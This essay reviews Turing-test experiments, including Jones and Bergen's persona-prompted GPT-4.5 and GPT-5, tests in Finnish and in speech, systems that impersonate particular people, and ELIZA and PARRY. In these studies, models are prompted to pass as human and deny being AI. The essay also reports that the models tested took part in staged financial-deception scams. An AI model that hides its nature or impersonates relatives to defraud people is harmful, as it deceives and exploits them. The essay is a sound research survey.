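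The screen looked like an ordinary messaging app. The interrogator sent the first message in both conversations. Each side could send one message at a time, up to 300 characters, with no pasting. The software delayed each machine reply by one second, plus about 0.3 seconds for each character of the reply, 0.03 seconds for each character of the message it answered, and a short random pause. A 20-character reply to a 40-character message therefore took about nine seconds. Interrogators could give a verdict before the five-minute limit. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes, with eight messages in each conversation.

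Even the prompt without a persona gave the model background facts, including the rules, recent news and the week's hit songs, and practical advice, such as to keep most messages under 30 characters and never to admit to being an AI. The persona prompt added two short passages on personality and style. The model was to be a 19-year-old who likes video games, is a bit nerdy and very chill, and does not pretend to know much. It was to leave out full stops and apostrophes, answer mostly in fewer than five words, and use slang such as "fr" and "ngl" but not constantly. Jones and Bergen chose this prompt and the two main models after trying out five prompts and seven models on visitors to their website.

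The next table gives the win rate of each machine, with the number of games in brackets. The last column combines the two groups.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific participants | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% (107) | 76% (147) | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% (108) | 65% (139) | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% (53) | 47% (70) | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% (65) | 42% (76) | 36% |
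| ELIZA | 18% (60) | 27% (73) | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% (54) | 25% (71) | 21% |

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate and raised LLaMa's by 18 percentage points. Without it, both models won significantly less than half of their games against the undergraduates. Their win rates against the Prolific participants were not significantly below half, but 70 and 76 games are too few to conclude that the models were indistinguishable from people. GPT-4.5 without the persona did not do significantly better in either group than ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s.

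Interrogators who were more confident tended to be wrong more often when they talked to GPT-4.5 with the persona. With ELIZA and GPT-4o, as expected, more confident interrogators were right more often.

Every machine did better against the Prolific participants than against the undergraduates. Across all six machines, the undergraduates picked the real person in 61% of games, while the Prolific participants did so in 47%. Jones and Bergen suggest that the undergraduates could draw on knowledge they shared with fellow students, such as the latest slang or where to have lunch on campus. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the undergraduates were more accurate with all but one of the questioning strategies that Jones and Bergen classified. They may have been better interrogators, or the human witnesses in their group may have been more convincing.

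The persona's age also favours the machines with the Prolific participants. The persona was 19, while the people it was compared with were 39 on average. An interrogator who pictures a typical stranger on the internet as young and terse would find the machine closer to that picture than the real person. But the effect can't be large, since GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt also beat the undergraduates, who were about the persona's age.

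Jones and Bergen published all the transcripts, and *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) reused 557 of the paired conversations to test how well language models do as judges.

### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Because five minutes divided between two conversations is short, Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment with 205 new Prolific participants and a fifteen-minute limit. Interrogators could not stop early. The median conversation grew from 8 messages to 22. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen gave the same persona prompt to GPT-5, the closest replacement.

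GPT-5 won 89 of its 150 games (59%), LLaMa won 84 of 151 (56%) and ELIZA won 16 of 95 (17%). Interrogators who had three times as long still did no better than chance at telling the person from either language model. GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was barely statistically significant, and LLaMa's was not significant.

More time may still have helped interrogators a little. LLaMa had won 65% of the five-minute games with Prolific participants and ELIZA 27%, and both did about ten points worse in the longer games, though either drop could be chance. Within the five-minute games, interrogators who talked for longer were more accurate against LLaMa but less accurate against ELIZA, perhaps because people who recognised ELIZA quickly stopped early. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.5 had, but it is hard to say whether the extra time explains this, because the model and the time limit changed together.

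The undergraduates, who were the more accurate group, did not play the longer games. LLaMa had won only 45% of its games against them. If its win rate against them also fell by nine points in longer games, it would win about 36%, and interrogators would be telling it from a person fairly reliably. The fifteen-minute result is therefore stronger evidence about paid online participants than about people in general.

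### Why the two three-party studies disagree

Interrogators spotted the machine in 97% of games in Christchurch and in 27% of Jones and Bergen's games with GPT-4.5 and the persona prompt. The two studies differ in at least the model, the prompt, the time allowed, the setting and the participants.

Temtsin and colleagues attributed the disagreement with Jones and Bergen's earlier studies to how long interrogators had. Their games with the computer lasted 14 minutes on average, and only 4 of their 74 games of either kind ended within five minutes. The fifteen-minute experiment weakens this explanation considerably, because Temtsin and colleagues recommended a limit of 14 to 23 minutes, which includes fifteen, for tests that use chance as the benchmark. Their own data also showed no effect of duration on whether interrogators were right, although 36 of 37 answers were correct, which left hardly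 any variation to explain. Still, interrogators with no time limit can continue until they are sure, and some in the fifteen-minute experiment may have needed longer.

Jones and Bergen point instead to the age of the models. They note that interrogators correctly identified older models more than 90% of the time in Temtsin's experiment and in Restrepo Echavarría's experiment on ChatGPT-4. Newer models probably do better in the test, but age cannot account for most of the gap. GPT-4 is slightly older than GPT-4-Turbo, yet its two-party results with a casual persona predict a three-party accuracy of only about 59%, far below 97%.

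The prompt is the most likely cause of most of the difference. In the 2023 experiment, changing only the prompt moved GPT-4's pass rate between 6% and 50%, though the 6% figure comes from only 18 games. In the split-screen experiment, the undergraduates correctly picked the person over GPT-4o without the persona 83% of the time. GPT-4o is newer than GPT-4-Turbo, and the undergraduates had only five minutes, so a capable model without a casual persona can fail almost as badly online as GPT-4-Turbo did in Christchurch. The Christchurch prompt also contained no news, course timetable or local details, so the model would have had to invent an answer to any question about campus life.

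The remaining gap between 83% and 97% is about 14 points, though samples of 54 and 37 games measure it only roughly. The setting may explain some of it. Interrogators and human witnesses who have come to a building, practised with the software and answered a question about their role probably take the game more seriously than people doing a paid task at home, and attentive human witnesses make it harder for the machine to pass as human. The fifteen-minute experiment does not weaken this explanation, because it also took place online with paid participants.

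Differences between the interrogators are a less convincing explanation. The Christchurch interrogators were mostly students with an average age of 22, much like the San Diego undergraduates, whom GPT-4.5 with the persona fooled in 69% of games. Excluding computer scientists probably made little difference, since Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between accuracy and knowledge of language models in their three-party experiments.

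A direct test would be to run the Christchurch protocol, with separate rooms and no time limit, on a model with the San Diego persona prompt and a proper typing delay. If interrogators still identified the machine nearly every time, the setting would matter far more than Jones and Bergen's results suggest. I expect interrogators would identify it much less often.

### How much of the result belongs to the prompt

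Temtsin and colleagues raised the main objection to Jones and Bergen's results before the 2026 paper appeared. They noticed that the casual persona strongly resembles Eugene Goostman, and suggested that the two-party passes came from "social engineering" in the prompt. Interrogators can easily excuse weak answers from a young, laconic character who doesn't know much. On this view, the people who wrote the prompt passed the test, because they knew what would seem human and the model only followed their instructions.

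Two details of the split-screen experiments strengthen the objection. Jones and Bergen chose the prompt by trying out several on real interrogators, so the machine was coached, while the human witnesses received only the rules and their goal. The prompt also limited the evidence an interrogator could collect. In the median five-minute conversation, the witness wrote about four messages. If the models kept most replies under five words, as instructed, the interrogator had perhaps 20 words to judge by. A 15-minute conversation would have raised that to about 55.

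Jones and Bergen at first called the question of who deserves the credit "a distinction without a difference". Their published paper gives fuller reasons. Every AI system needs some instruction from people, and ELIZA's behaviour also comes from rules that a person wrote. Without any prompt, a language model would fail for the trivial reason that it would admit to being an AI. Developers could train a model to behave permanently as the prompt directs, so that it needed no prompt.

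The comparison with ELIZA is a weak argument, since most people would credit ELIZA's few successes to Weizenbaum. The point about admitting to being an AI is true but irrelevant here, because even the prompt without a persona told the models to pretend to be human and never give themselves away, and they still won only 36% and 38% of their games. Training is a better argument, because people don't usually discount someone's manners for having been learned from others. But if developers have to choose the manners, as they do when they write a prompt, the model has not worked out for itself how to seem human.

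The data provide stronger evidence that success depends on the model as well as the prompt. With the same persona prompt, GPT-4.5 had a win rate of 73% and LLaMa had 56%, although the two models did about equally well without it. In the 2023 experiment, the best prompt passed 50% of the time with GPT-4 and 14% with GPT-3.5. Keeping up a character through an unpredictable conversation evidently takes considerable skill, and some models have more of it than others.

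In the published paper, Jones and Bergen concede more than they did in the earlier version, writing that even very capable models cannot easily infer which behaviours will look human unless somebody tells them. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human-like, but may lack "the ability to figure out what it would take". This seems the right reading of the table. The win rates with the persona measure how well a model can carry out a good plan for seeming human, while the win rates without it come closer to measuring whether the model can devise one.

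The 73% figure is more relevant to fraud, because a fraudster can write a persona prompt as easily as a researcher can. The 36% figure is closer to what a model does on its own initiative, although the model was still given a good deal of advice in that test.

Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, also call the effect strongly prompt-dependent, but they support this by comparing GPT-4.5's 73% with the 49.7% of the best GPT-4 prompt. Those figures come from different models in different kinds of test, and both models had a persona. Comparing the two prompts within the 2026 paper gives much better evidence for the same conclusion.

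Jones and Bergen also suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. An experimenter could test this by giving the persona prompt to half of the human witnesses. If those witnesses' win rate against the model rose to about 50%, the persona would explain why GPT-4.5 beat real people. The result would also show that interrogators cannot tell the model from a person following the same prompt, which is arguably a fairer test of imitation.

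### Models released since GPT-5

Live tests lag behind model releases. Segersven and Henttonen tested ChatGPT 5.2, but in Finnish and in only 36 games. Wellyanto and colleagues ran a three-party game in which a system built on a language model imitated one particular person, which is a different task. GPT-5 appears to be the newest model tested in a large live experiment on ordinary English conversation between strangers.

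Part of the reason is that every three-party game needs two people online at the same time. Another is that companies change and withdraw their models. GPT-4.5, which has the highest win rate in the 2026 paper, was no longer available when Jones and Bergen ran their own replication. They reached GPT-5 through a label that pointed to the latest chat version, so a researcher who uses the same label later may get a different model. LLaMa-3.1-405B is easier to test again because Meta released its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download. It is the weaker of the two models that passed the five-minute test, but the only one that later interrogators could question in exactly the same form.

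## Tests in other languages, in speech, and of particular people

Most participants in the live tests were strangers who typed short messages to each other in English, and the machine only had to seem human. Other researchers have changed the language, moved the conversation from text to speech, or asked the machine to pass for a particular person. Machines did well in some of these tests and badly in others, depending a good deal on who the judges were and what they knew.

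### Passing as a member of a group

For about two decades, sociologists have used imitation games to study groups of people. *Quantifying the Tacit* (Collins and Evans, 2014) describes the method, in which a judge who belongs to a group puts typed questions to a real member and to an outsider pretending to be one, then has to say which is which. *Introducing the Competence Imitation Game* (Segersven and Mannila) gives the example of Scots trying to tell fellow Scots from English people pretending to be Scottish.

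Collins and Evans wanted to measure what they call interactional expertise, the ability to talk about an activity like its practitioners without being able to do it. According to Physics World's *spot the physicist*, Collins had spent so long among physicists searching for gravitational waves that he could more or less pass as one of them.

In the best-known experiment, colour-blind people pretended to have normal colour vision, and judges could not tell them from people who had it. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) quotes Collins's explanation that colour-blind people have been immersed in the language of colour perceivers all their lives. Times Higher Education's *Expert opinions* mentions a Danish colleague who was studying whether childless midwives could answer questions about childbirth well enough to convince mothers. Minorities generally imitate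 the majority better than the majority imitates them, presumably because minorities hear the majority talk all the time.

A language model is an extreme case of an outsider who knows a group only through its talk. The colour-blind result suggests that missing experience need not give the model away if it has been trained on enough of the right conversation. Segersven and Henttonen take from this research the idea that passing depends on the judges as well as the outsider. Judges identify an outsider when their knowledge of what marks a member exceeds the outsider's fluency. A model that passes among American strangers might therefore fail among people who share a less widely documented way of talking.

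### The Finnish test

Segersven and Henttonen chose Finland because they expected a language model to struggle there. Training data contain far less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish is very different from the formal language of most published text. Finns also use AI more than most Europeans, so they might recognise its style. In an earlier imitation game, even second-generation Finnish Somalis found it hard to pass as majority Finns. Segersven and Henttonen preregistered the prediction that judges would identify the model more often than chance.

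Thirty-six people recruited through Tampere University in May 2026 finished the experiment. Everyone acted as judge and human witness at the same time. Each question went to another participant and to ChatGPT 5.2, and the two answers appeared together, so judges could not use response speed to tell them apart. The judge then picked the answer they thought was human and typed a reason. Judges did this for at least three questions before giving a final verdict. Games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but judges asked only about five questions each, so the extra time did not produce much longer conversations than in the English tests.

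The researchers also switched to a persona prompt written by the model. They briefly described the experiment to it and asked it for instructions that would make a language model a credible imitator. The model suggested the persona of a Finn aged 18 to 35, a student or a working adult, who wants to seem ordinary rather than intelligent or helpful. The character may forget details, dodge questions and be mildly sarcastic, but has to avoid lists, balanced arguments and constant friendly agreement. Segersven and Henttonen added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer.

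The model passed, though 36 games are weak evidence. The self-written prompt is arguably the more interesting result, because Jones and Bergen doubted that models could easily work out for themselves how to seem human. ChatGPT 5.2 apparently could, at least when asked. It may have learned from published accounts of earlier tests, which describe personas that worked. The length instruction also removed a difference that judges might have noticed, and Segersven and Henttonen say they do not know how much that mattered.

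They sorted all 178 question-by-question verdicts by the kind of evidence the judge relied on. An identification ratio below 0 means that more verdicts were wrong than right.

| What the judge relied on | Verdicts | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A personal self, such as memories, feelings and tastes | 73 | 0.14 |
| Language, such as slang, grammar and typing errors | 58 | −0.35 |
| Known habits and limits of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
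| Physical surroundings and the senses | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Judges who went by language did much worse than chance, and half of them started that way. Sixteen judges gave colloquial Finnish as a reason in 23 verdicts, always as a sign that the respondent was human. Two of those verdicts were right, 15 were wrong and six were undecided. One judge asked what advice the respondents would give their ten-year-old selves. The model left out a comma and used a spoken form roughly like "gonna", while the person wrote in tidier sentences and recommended buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge took the model for the human because of its style.

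Without the 58 language verdicts, the other 120 have a ratio of about 0.13, slightly better than guessing. The categories are rough, since the two researchers at first disagreed about 39% of the verdicts, but the misjudgment of slang is too lopsided to be explained by coding errors. In imitation games between human groups, language is usually the most accurate clue, because outsiders make mistakes with local ways of speaking. The Finnish judges seem to have relied on the same clue, which failed because the machine could write slang on request.

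These results do not show that ChatGPT 5.2 is more fluent in Finnish culture than the Finnish Somalis who failed to pass. Judges in the earlier game were trying to spot a member of a minority and judges in this one a machine, so they presumably asked different questions and distrusted different answers. The ChatGPT experiment also compared the judges with chance and had no English-language arm, so it cannot show whether Finnish made the model's task any harder.

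The Finnish participants may also have had too little in common to test each other on. They shared only a country, whereas the undergraduates who did better than online workers in Jones and Bergen's study shared a campus.

### Rock climbers

Judges who share an activity have more to ask about. In the pilot study *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?* (Segersven and Arminen, 2025), rock climbers asked whatever they thought would distinguish a fellow climber from ChatGPT-4. The model passed in several areas of talk but not on bodily experience. Segersven and Mannila add that it reproduced climbing jargon and facts convincingly but fell short when discussing fear and the discipline of training.

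This is hard to reconcile with the colour-blind experiment, in which people passed without having had the experience in question. One possible explanation is that colour-blind people learned from a lifetime of conversation with colour perceivers who corrected and reacted to them, and a model that learns from text does not get that feedback. Another is that ChatGPT-4 gave general answers where a climber would have told a story, which a newer model or a better prompt would fix. The Finnish results somewhat support the second explanation, because judges who relied on physical surroundings and the senses did no better than chance against ChatGPT 5.2. But those judges gave only 14 verdicts and had no special activity in common.

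Segersven and Mannila also describe a game with professional programmers. A judge asked what the respondents do when they get stuck. The model listed sensible steps, from reading the error messages to asking colleagues. The programmer began by saying that it depends on the problem, and the judge correctly identified that answer as the programmer's. The judge explained that real problems vary too much for a single procedure, which takes some programming experience to know, and that the other answer read like a list, which a non-programmer could also notice.

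### Speech

Turing's game used a teleprinter, which excluded tone of voice, but *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested spoken conversation. It covered nine speech-to-speech systems, which listen to a spoken remark and answer aloud: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3, Kimi-K1.5, ChatGLM-4.5, Hunyuan-TurboS, Doubao-Pro 1.5 and iFLYTEK-Spark. Volunteers recorded conversations with them in a studio, in English or Chinese. For most of the test recordings, the system was told to play a role, such as the speaker's mother hearing about a poor exam mark, and not to mention its identity.

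The listeners heard three types of dialogue, mostly 20 to 60 seconds long. Some were between a person and a speech system, and some were between two people. In the third type, which Li and colleagues call "pseudo-human", text-to-speech programs read out both parts of a script. Li and colleagues adapted some of these scripts from human conversations and had GPT-4o write the others. In an online game, 397 people gave 2,968 verdicts on whether the second speaker was a human or a machine. The listeners could not ask questions, so this was a displaced test.

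| Dialogue | Correct verdicts | Second speaker judged human |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 70% | 70% |
| Person and speech system | 84% | 16% |
| Synthesised script | 64% | 36% |

Overall, the listeners were right 73% of the time, but a listener who always answered "machine" would have scored about 67%, because about two-thirds of the test dialogues had a machine as the second speaker. The separate pass rates are more informative. Real people passed 70% of the time and speech systems 16%, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.5. The interrogators in Jones and Bergen's 2024 study separated people from ELIZA with a d′ of 1.2. The two tests are very different, but people spotted these speech systems from a short recording at least as well as the interrogators spotted ELIZA by questioning it.

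No system passed. The highest pass rates were Kimi's 31% in English and GPT-4o's 23% in Chinese. Real people passed 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The English figure for people looks unreliable, because their combined rate is also 70%, which is possible only if nearly all the verdicts on human speakers concerned Chinese dialogues. The English figure probably comes from a couple of dozen verdicts at most.

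Some of the design choices helped the machines. Li and colleagues discarded recordings in which a system revealed that it was an AI, evened out the pauses between speakers, and left out many human conversations with interruptions, because most of the systems could not interrupt. The systems still clearly failed, but the verdicts date from September 2025 or earlier, and newer voice systems may do better.

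To find out what gave the machines away, Li and colleagues had 36 graduate students rate the dialogues on 18 features, from 1 (machine-like) to 5 (human-like). The systems came close to people on remembering what had been said, on logical coherence and on pronunciation. They did worse on the following:

- Their rhythm and intonation were too regular, and they stressed the wrong words or none.
- They rarely hedged, said "um" or made breathing sounds.
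- Their voices conveyed even less emotion than their words did.
- They agreed, thanked and apologised too much, and spoke in the formal style of written text.

One example is a system that responds to a plan to spend five days in Korea with "That's absolutely amazing". Some of these faults, such as gushing, can also appear in typed replies, and the persona prompts in the text experiments told the models to avoid that kind of polish.

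The ratings are weaker evidence than the verdicts. Three experts who knew which speakers were machines checked the ratings and changed 29% of the scores, by about two points on average. Some of the difference between machines and people may therefore reflect how the experts expected a machine to sound.

The synthesised scripts also had artificial voices, yet listeners judged them human more than twice as often as they did the speech systems. Li and colleagues infer that the systems fall short in how they take part in a conversation, as well as in voice quality. This seems right, but the scripts had an easier task, because a writer had already put in the "um"s and nobody had to compose a reply to a live speaker.

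The listeners most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time, and the least familiar 64%. Familiarity made no consistent difference in Jones and Bergen's text experiments. Perhaps people who talk to voice assistants learn what they sound like, whereas a persona prompt makes typed conversations unlike the ones regular ChatGPT users are used to.

In *The Conversational Action Test*, Albert, Housley and colleagues (2025) compared service calls handled by an artificial agent with similar calls between people, and studied the practices through which the agent passes for human. Outside an experiment, a caller who wants to make a booking has little reason to wonder about the other party's rhythm, so a system that most listeners recognise as artificial when asked could still go unnoticed.

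### One particular person

Wellyanto and colleagues asked whether a machine could pass for someone the interrogator knows. In their Personal Imitation Game, the interrogator chats with a "target" and an impersonator for up to ten minutes and must identify the real target. All three share one chat room and know each other. They discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and may not ask personal questions that would immediately reveal the target.

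People first played without a machine. In 30 rounds among ten groups of three friends, interrogators picked the real target 17 times (57%), which is not distinguishable from chance. This baseline makes the later results harder to interpret, because if people can barely tell a friend from another friend's imitation, a machine can do as well as a friend without knowing its target very well. The ban on personal questions probably explains much of the difficulty, because shared memories are the best evidence that friends have.

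Wellyanto and colleagues then built a system to imitate the paper's lead author. It drew on 434,085 messages that he and his correspondents exchanged between 2013 and 2024. For each reply, software searched these messages for the 50 passages most similar to the current chat and passed them to Google's model Gemini 1.5 Pro. The prompt also contained a short autobiography, the results of a personality test and a description of his writing habits. The researchers did not train the model further. They delayed its replies to about 25 seconds, close to the typical human delay of 26 seconds.

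Twenty of the author's friends played against the system without knowing that a machine was involved. In one round, the system took the author's place while a friend tried to impersonate him, and interrogators picked the system as the author in 7 of 10 games. In another, the system competed with the author himself, and interrogators correctly picked him in 13 of 20. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that neither result is distinguishable from chance. The 95% interval for the second runs from 43% to 82%, so friends may be unable to tell the system from the author, or they may identify him correctly about four times out of five.

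The comparison with the author had other problems. His friends had already read the system's messages in the earlier round, which could have helped them recognise it. But the author was answering two chats at once, which may have made him sound less like himself.

The friends' comments are more informative than the scores. They noticed that the system overdid the author's style. It used too many emojis, repeated "Yo bruh" in the same format three times, and said "let's gooooo" early in the conversation when the author normally saves it for the end. It also failed to object when an interrogator called it incompetent. One friend recognised the real author by a reference to New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The system had seen the same exchange but missed the reference.

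These mistakes did not necessarily reveal a machine, because a friend doing a bad impression would also overuse someone's catchphrases. Only 6 of the 20 friends said afterwards that they had suspected an AI, and they said so after a question that raised the possibility. Interrogators in an ordinary Turing test know that one witness is a machine, so they might have interpreted the same repetitions differently.

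Two related studies put the question in other ways.

| | Personal Imitation Game | IMPersona | Individual Turing Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's task | Pick the real friend out of two people in a chat | Say whether one chat partner is the friend or an AI | Rank six written replies by how likely the person is to have written them |
| People imitated | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Judges | 20 friends | 114 acquaintances | 7 friends and 5 strangers |
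| Main result | Judges chose the system over the real person in 7 of 20 games | The best system passed in 44% of chats, real people in 71% | Friends most often put the real reply first, strangers did not |

In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) told judges they might be talking to an AI and gave them three minutes per chat. The best system was a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, trained further on the person's own messages and connected to a store of summarised memories. It passed 44% of the time, compared with 71% for the real people. The best system that relied on a prompt instead of extra training, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed 25% of the time. The rates for the Llama system and the real people give a d′ of 0.68, which predicts that judges would pick the real person about 68% of the time in a three-party test. That is close to the 65% in the Personal Imitation Game, but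 the sample there was small, so the agreement could be a coincidence.

Judges who often texted the person were better at spotting the imitation, and so were judges with more experience of AI. How close they felt to the person made no significant difference, and even friends and siblings had trouble if they rarely texted. This makes sense if judges recognise someone's typing rather than their character. Questions about current events or about where the other person was just then consistently exposed the systems, which had no access to that information. Asking directly whether the partner was an AI did not work.

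Training cost less than $5 per person, so fraudsters could afford it. Shi and colleagues also got every model they tested to take part in a financial deception, such as inventing an emergency to ask for money. Anyone who suspects that a message from a relative is fake could try the judges' more successful questions, but a system with live access to news or the relative's location might be able to answer them.

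Wellyanto and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that the choice of judge determines how hard it is to impersonate someone. *IMPersona* is weak evidence for this, because all its judges knew the person and it had no strangers for comparison. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did compare friends with strangers. It used ten years of one volunteer's private messages to build five systems that imitated the volunteer, all based on the model Qwen2.5-7B. The systems and the volunteer answered the same 60 questions, half of them everyday chat and half about opinions. Seven people who had been the volunteer's friends for at least three years and five strangers then ranked the replies. The strangers had only a basic profile of the volunteer, such as education and work experience.

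The friends ranked the volunteer's own reply first more often than any system's. The strangers significantly preferred one system's replies to the volunteer's. That system looked up relevant memories but had no further training on the volunteer's messages, and the friends ranked it among the worst. The friends' favourite systems combined memories with extra training, which had taught them the volunteer's short, informal style. The strangers could not recognise that style, so they presumably preferred whichever reply sounded most like a reasonable person with that profile.

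Because everyone ranked the same replies, the difference must come from the judges. But there were only 12 judges, and the significance tests appear to treat every ranking as independent, so the exact figures are less reliable than the direction of the difference. Ranking single replies is easier to organise than a conversation, but it leaves out the follow-up questions that exposed the systems in *IMPersona*.

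Even when the judges are friends of the person being imitated, each knows that person slightly differently. An early version of Wellyanto and colleagues' system was polite and reserved when given only the lead author's WhatsApp messages, mostly to family, and aggressively flirty when given only his Tinder messages. Both chatbots imitated messages he had really written, but his relatives would probably have rejected the second at once.

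## How people decide that they are talking to a human

An interrogator who meets a stranger has only general ideas of how people and machines talk, whereas a friend can compare each message with memories of a particular person. The interrogator can decide that a witness is human because it sounds like a person or because it doesn't sound like a machine. Jones and Bergen describe the Turing test as a measure of how well a witness fits the interrogator's model of a human or departs from the interrogator's model of an AI.

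An experiment with written answers suggests that people judge whether a text seems human separately from whether it seems machine-written. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed people short stories about deception, irony or misunderstanding, each with one response from a person and one from a GPT model. People had to find the human's response in some trials and the machine's in others. The two tasks were logically the same, since finding one response identified the other, but people did better when they looked for the machine. With GPT-5's responses, their sensitivity (d′) was 0.77 when they looked for the machine and 0.27 when they looked for the human. With GPT-4's, it was 1.36 and 1.10. At least for short written answers, people apparently had a more accurate idea of how a machine writes than of how a person writes.

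### The ELIZA effect

Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained why he made his program play a psychotherapist. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist knows nothing about boats. Someone talking to the program likewise credits it with knowledge and insight that it lacks, and so keeps the sense of being understood.

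The users also had to cooperate. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) reports that he told people to imagine a problem, pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist and never leave that role. When they left it, the replies quickly got worse. He reprinted ELIZA's best-known conversation, with a young woman who is unhappy about her boyfriend and her father, and pointed out that its continuity is an illusion, since every reply except the last responds only to the message just before it.

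According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), Weizenbaum built ELIZA for experiments on how people interpret what a machine tells them, not to pass Turing's test. Some early users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, but the story he retold most often is about his secretary, who knew it was a machine. She had watched him work on the program for a long time. One day she asked to try it, and after a few sentences she asked him to leave the room.

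The episode alarmed Weizenbaum. He wrote in his 1976 book that very short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in Berry and Ciston, 2024). The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* describes the underlying fear that people who credit computers with thoughts and feelings will form harmful attachments to them and trust their decisions over human intuition. The name "ELIZA effect" came later. Berry and Ciston cite the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who defined it in 1995 as people's tendency to read far more understanding than is warranted into words that a computer has strung together.

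"Delusional" seems too strong for the secretary, who had no false belief about what she was typing to. She may not have wanted her employer to read her messages. The famous conversation is also weaker evidence than it looks. Berry and Ciston found several versions of it, and hand-edited records suggest someone tidied it up before publication.

Nearly sixty years later, ELIZA still fools some people, but apparently for a different reason. Interrogators in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games picked it as the human 23% of the time. Jones and Bergen accept that this partly supports critics who think judges see human traits too readily. But many of the interrogators who chose ELIZA said it did not behave like an AI. One wrote that it was sarcastic, and another that an AI would not be so rude. Unlike Weizenbaum's users, who overlooked the program's lack of understanding, these interrogators noticed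 its poor replies and took them as evidence of a person, because they expected a modern AI to do better.

### PARRY

In the early 1970s Kenneth Colby and his colleagues at Stanford wrote a program, known as PARRY, that simulated a paranoid patient. Colby and Hilf (1972) explain how it worked in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*. The program searched each message for patterns that it classed as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. An insult raised a variable called anger, a threat raised one called fear, and both raised mistrust. Kind or neutral messages lowered all three. The program then chose a ready-made reply from a list that suited the topic and the current levels, such as a counter-attack when anger was high.

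If PARRY recognised nothing in a message, it asked what the interviewer meant, carried on with the current topic or started a new one. Such replies would usually suggest that a person had not understood, but PARRY simulated a paranoid patient, in whom they look like symptoms. In one interview the psychiatrist asked PARRY how it liked the hospital, and it replied that it didn't communicate much with others. An odd reply is evidence of a machine only if a machine would give it more often than the kind of person the judge has in mind, and a paranoid patient might well give this one.

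Eight psychiatrists each interviewed, by teletype, a real paranoid patient and PARRY, a program that simulated one. Colby and Hilf then sent pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists, told them that one of the two patients was a program, and asked them to identify it. Of the 41 who answered, 21 were right (51%). Colby and Hilf sent the same pairs to 100 computer scientists, and 32 of the 67 who answered were right (48%). Neither group did better than guessing, even though the psychiatrists knew how patients talk and the computer scientists knew what programs could do.

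This is a null result from a small sample. The 95% interval for the psychiatrists runs from about 36% to 66%, and all the transcripts came from at most eight patients. The test was also easy for the program. The interviewers did not know that one of their patients was a machine, so they had no reason to try to expose it, and the judges could only read the resulting transcripts. Colby and Hilf admit that PARRY would fail if people with expertise in both fields conducted the interviews.

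Programmers have used the same kind of excuse ever since. PARRY's illness excused replies that showed too little understanding, and Temtsin and colleagues suggest that Eugene Goostman's youth may have made judges more tolerant in the same way. The introverted 19-year-old in Jones and Bergen's persona prompt serves a partly different purpose. Judges are more likely to recognise a modern language model because it knows too much and writes too well, and the persona makes brief, careless and ignorant replies plausible.

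### What interrogators ask about

Jones and Bergen classified what the interrogators did in each game, and a game could fall into several categories. In 61% of games the interrogator made small talk about the witness's day, job or other personal details. In 50% the interrogator probed social and emotional qualities such as opinions, humour and feelings. Interrogators asked outright whether the witness was human in 19% of games, and tested whether it knew about its surroundings, such as the weather or the layout of the game screen, in 13%. They asked questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined, in only 12%.

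The most common reasons interrogators gave for their verdicts, at 27%, concerned linguistic style, such as a typing error or wording that seemed more human. Another 23% concerned how the conversation went, for example that a witness kept avoiding questions. Many interrogators reported only a gut feeling.

Jones and Bergen suggest that computers have become so good at logic and arithmetic that people no longer treat these as signs of a human and look for social intelligence instead. The figures are consistent with this, but people also tend to make small talk in a five-minute chat with a stranger, whatever they think about machines. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models won because they made mistakes like a human would, and that he doubted Turing had this in mind.

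### Cues that go with correct verdicts

Interrogators were most often right when they sent something strange, such as random keystrokes or nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model drop its instructions. Few interrogators tried either. Questions about the weather and about human experiences were among the least effective. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so they can easily produce suitable answers.

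Interrogators were most accurate when they based their decision on how directly a witness handled questions or on what the witness did not know. One interrogator correctly identified a witness as human because the witness didn't know something the interrogator thought any AI should know.

These are correlations, and Jones and Bergen warn that the odd messages may not have worked by themselves. People who think of sending nonsense may simply be better interrogators. A second difficulty is that the accuracy figures for each strategy and reason combine games against very different machines. One of the reasons that Jones and Bergen quote for a verdict is that a witness "always asks question back", which is exactly what ELIZA does. Interrogators were right in 77% of games against ELIZA and in 27% against GPT-4.5 with the persona. Suppose that interrogators gave some reason in 40 games against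 ELIZA and 10 against GPT-4.5, and that it did nothing to help them. Its accuracy would still be

(40 × 0.77 + 10 × 0.27) / 50 = 67%

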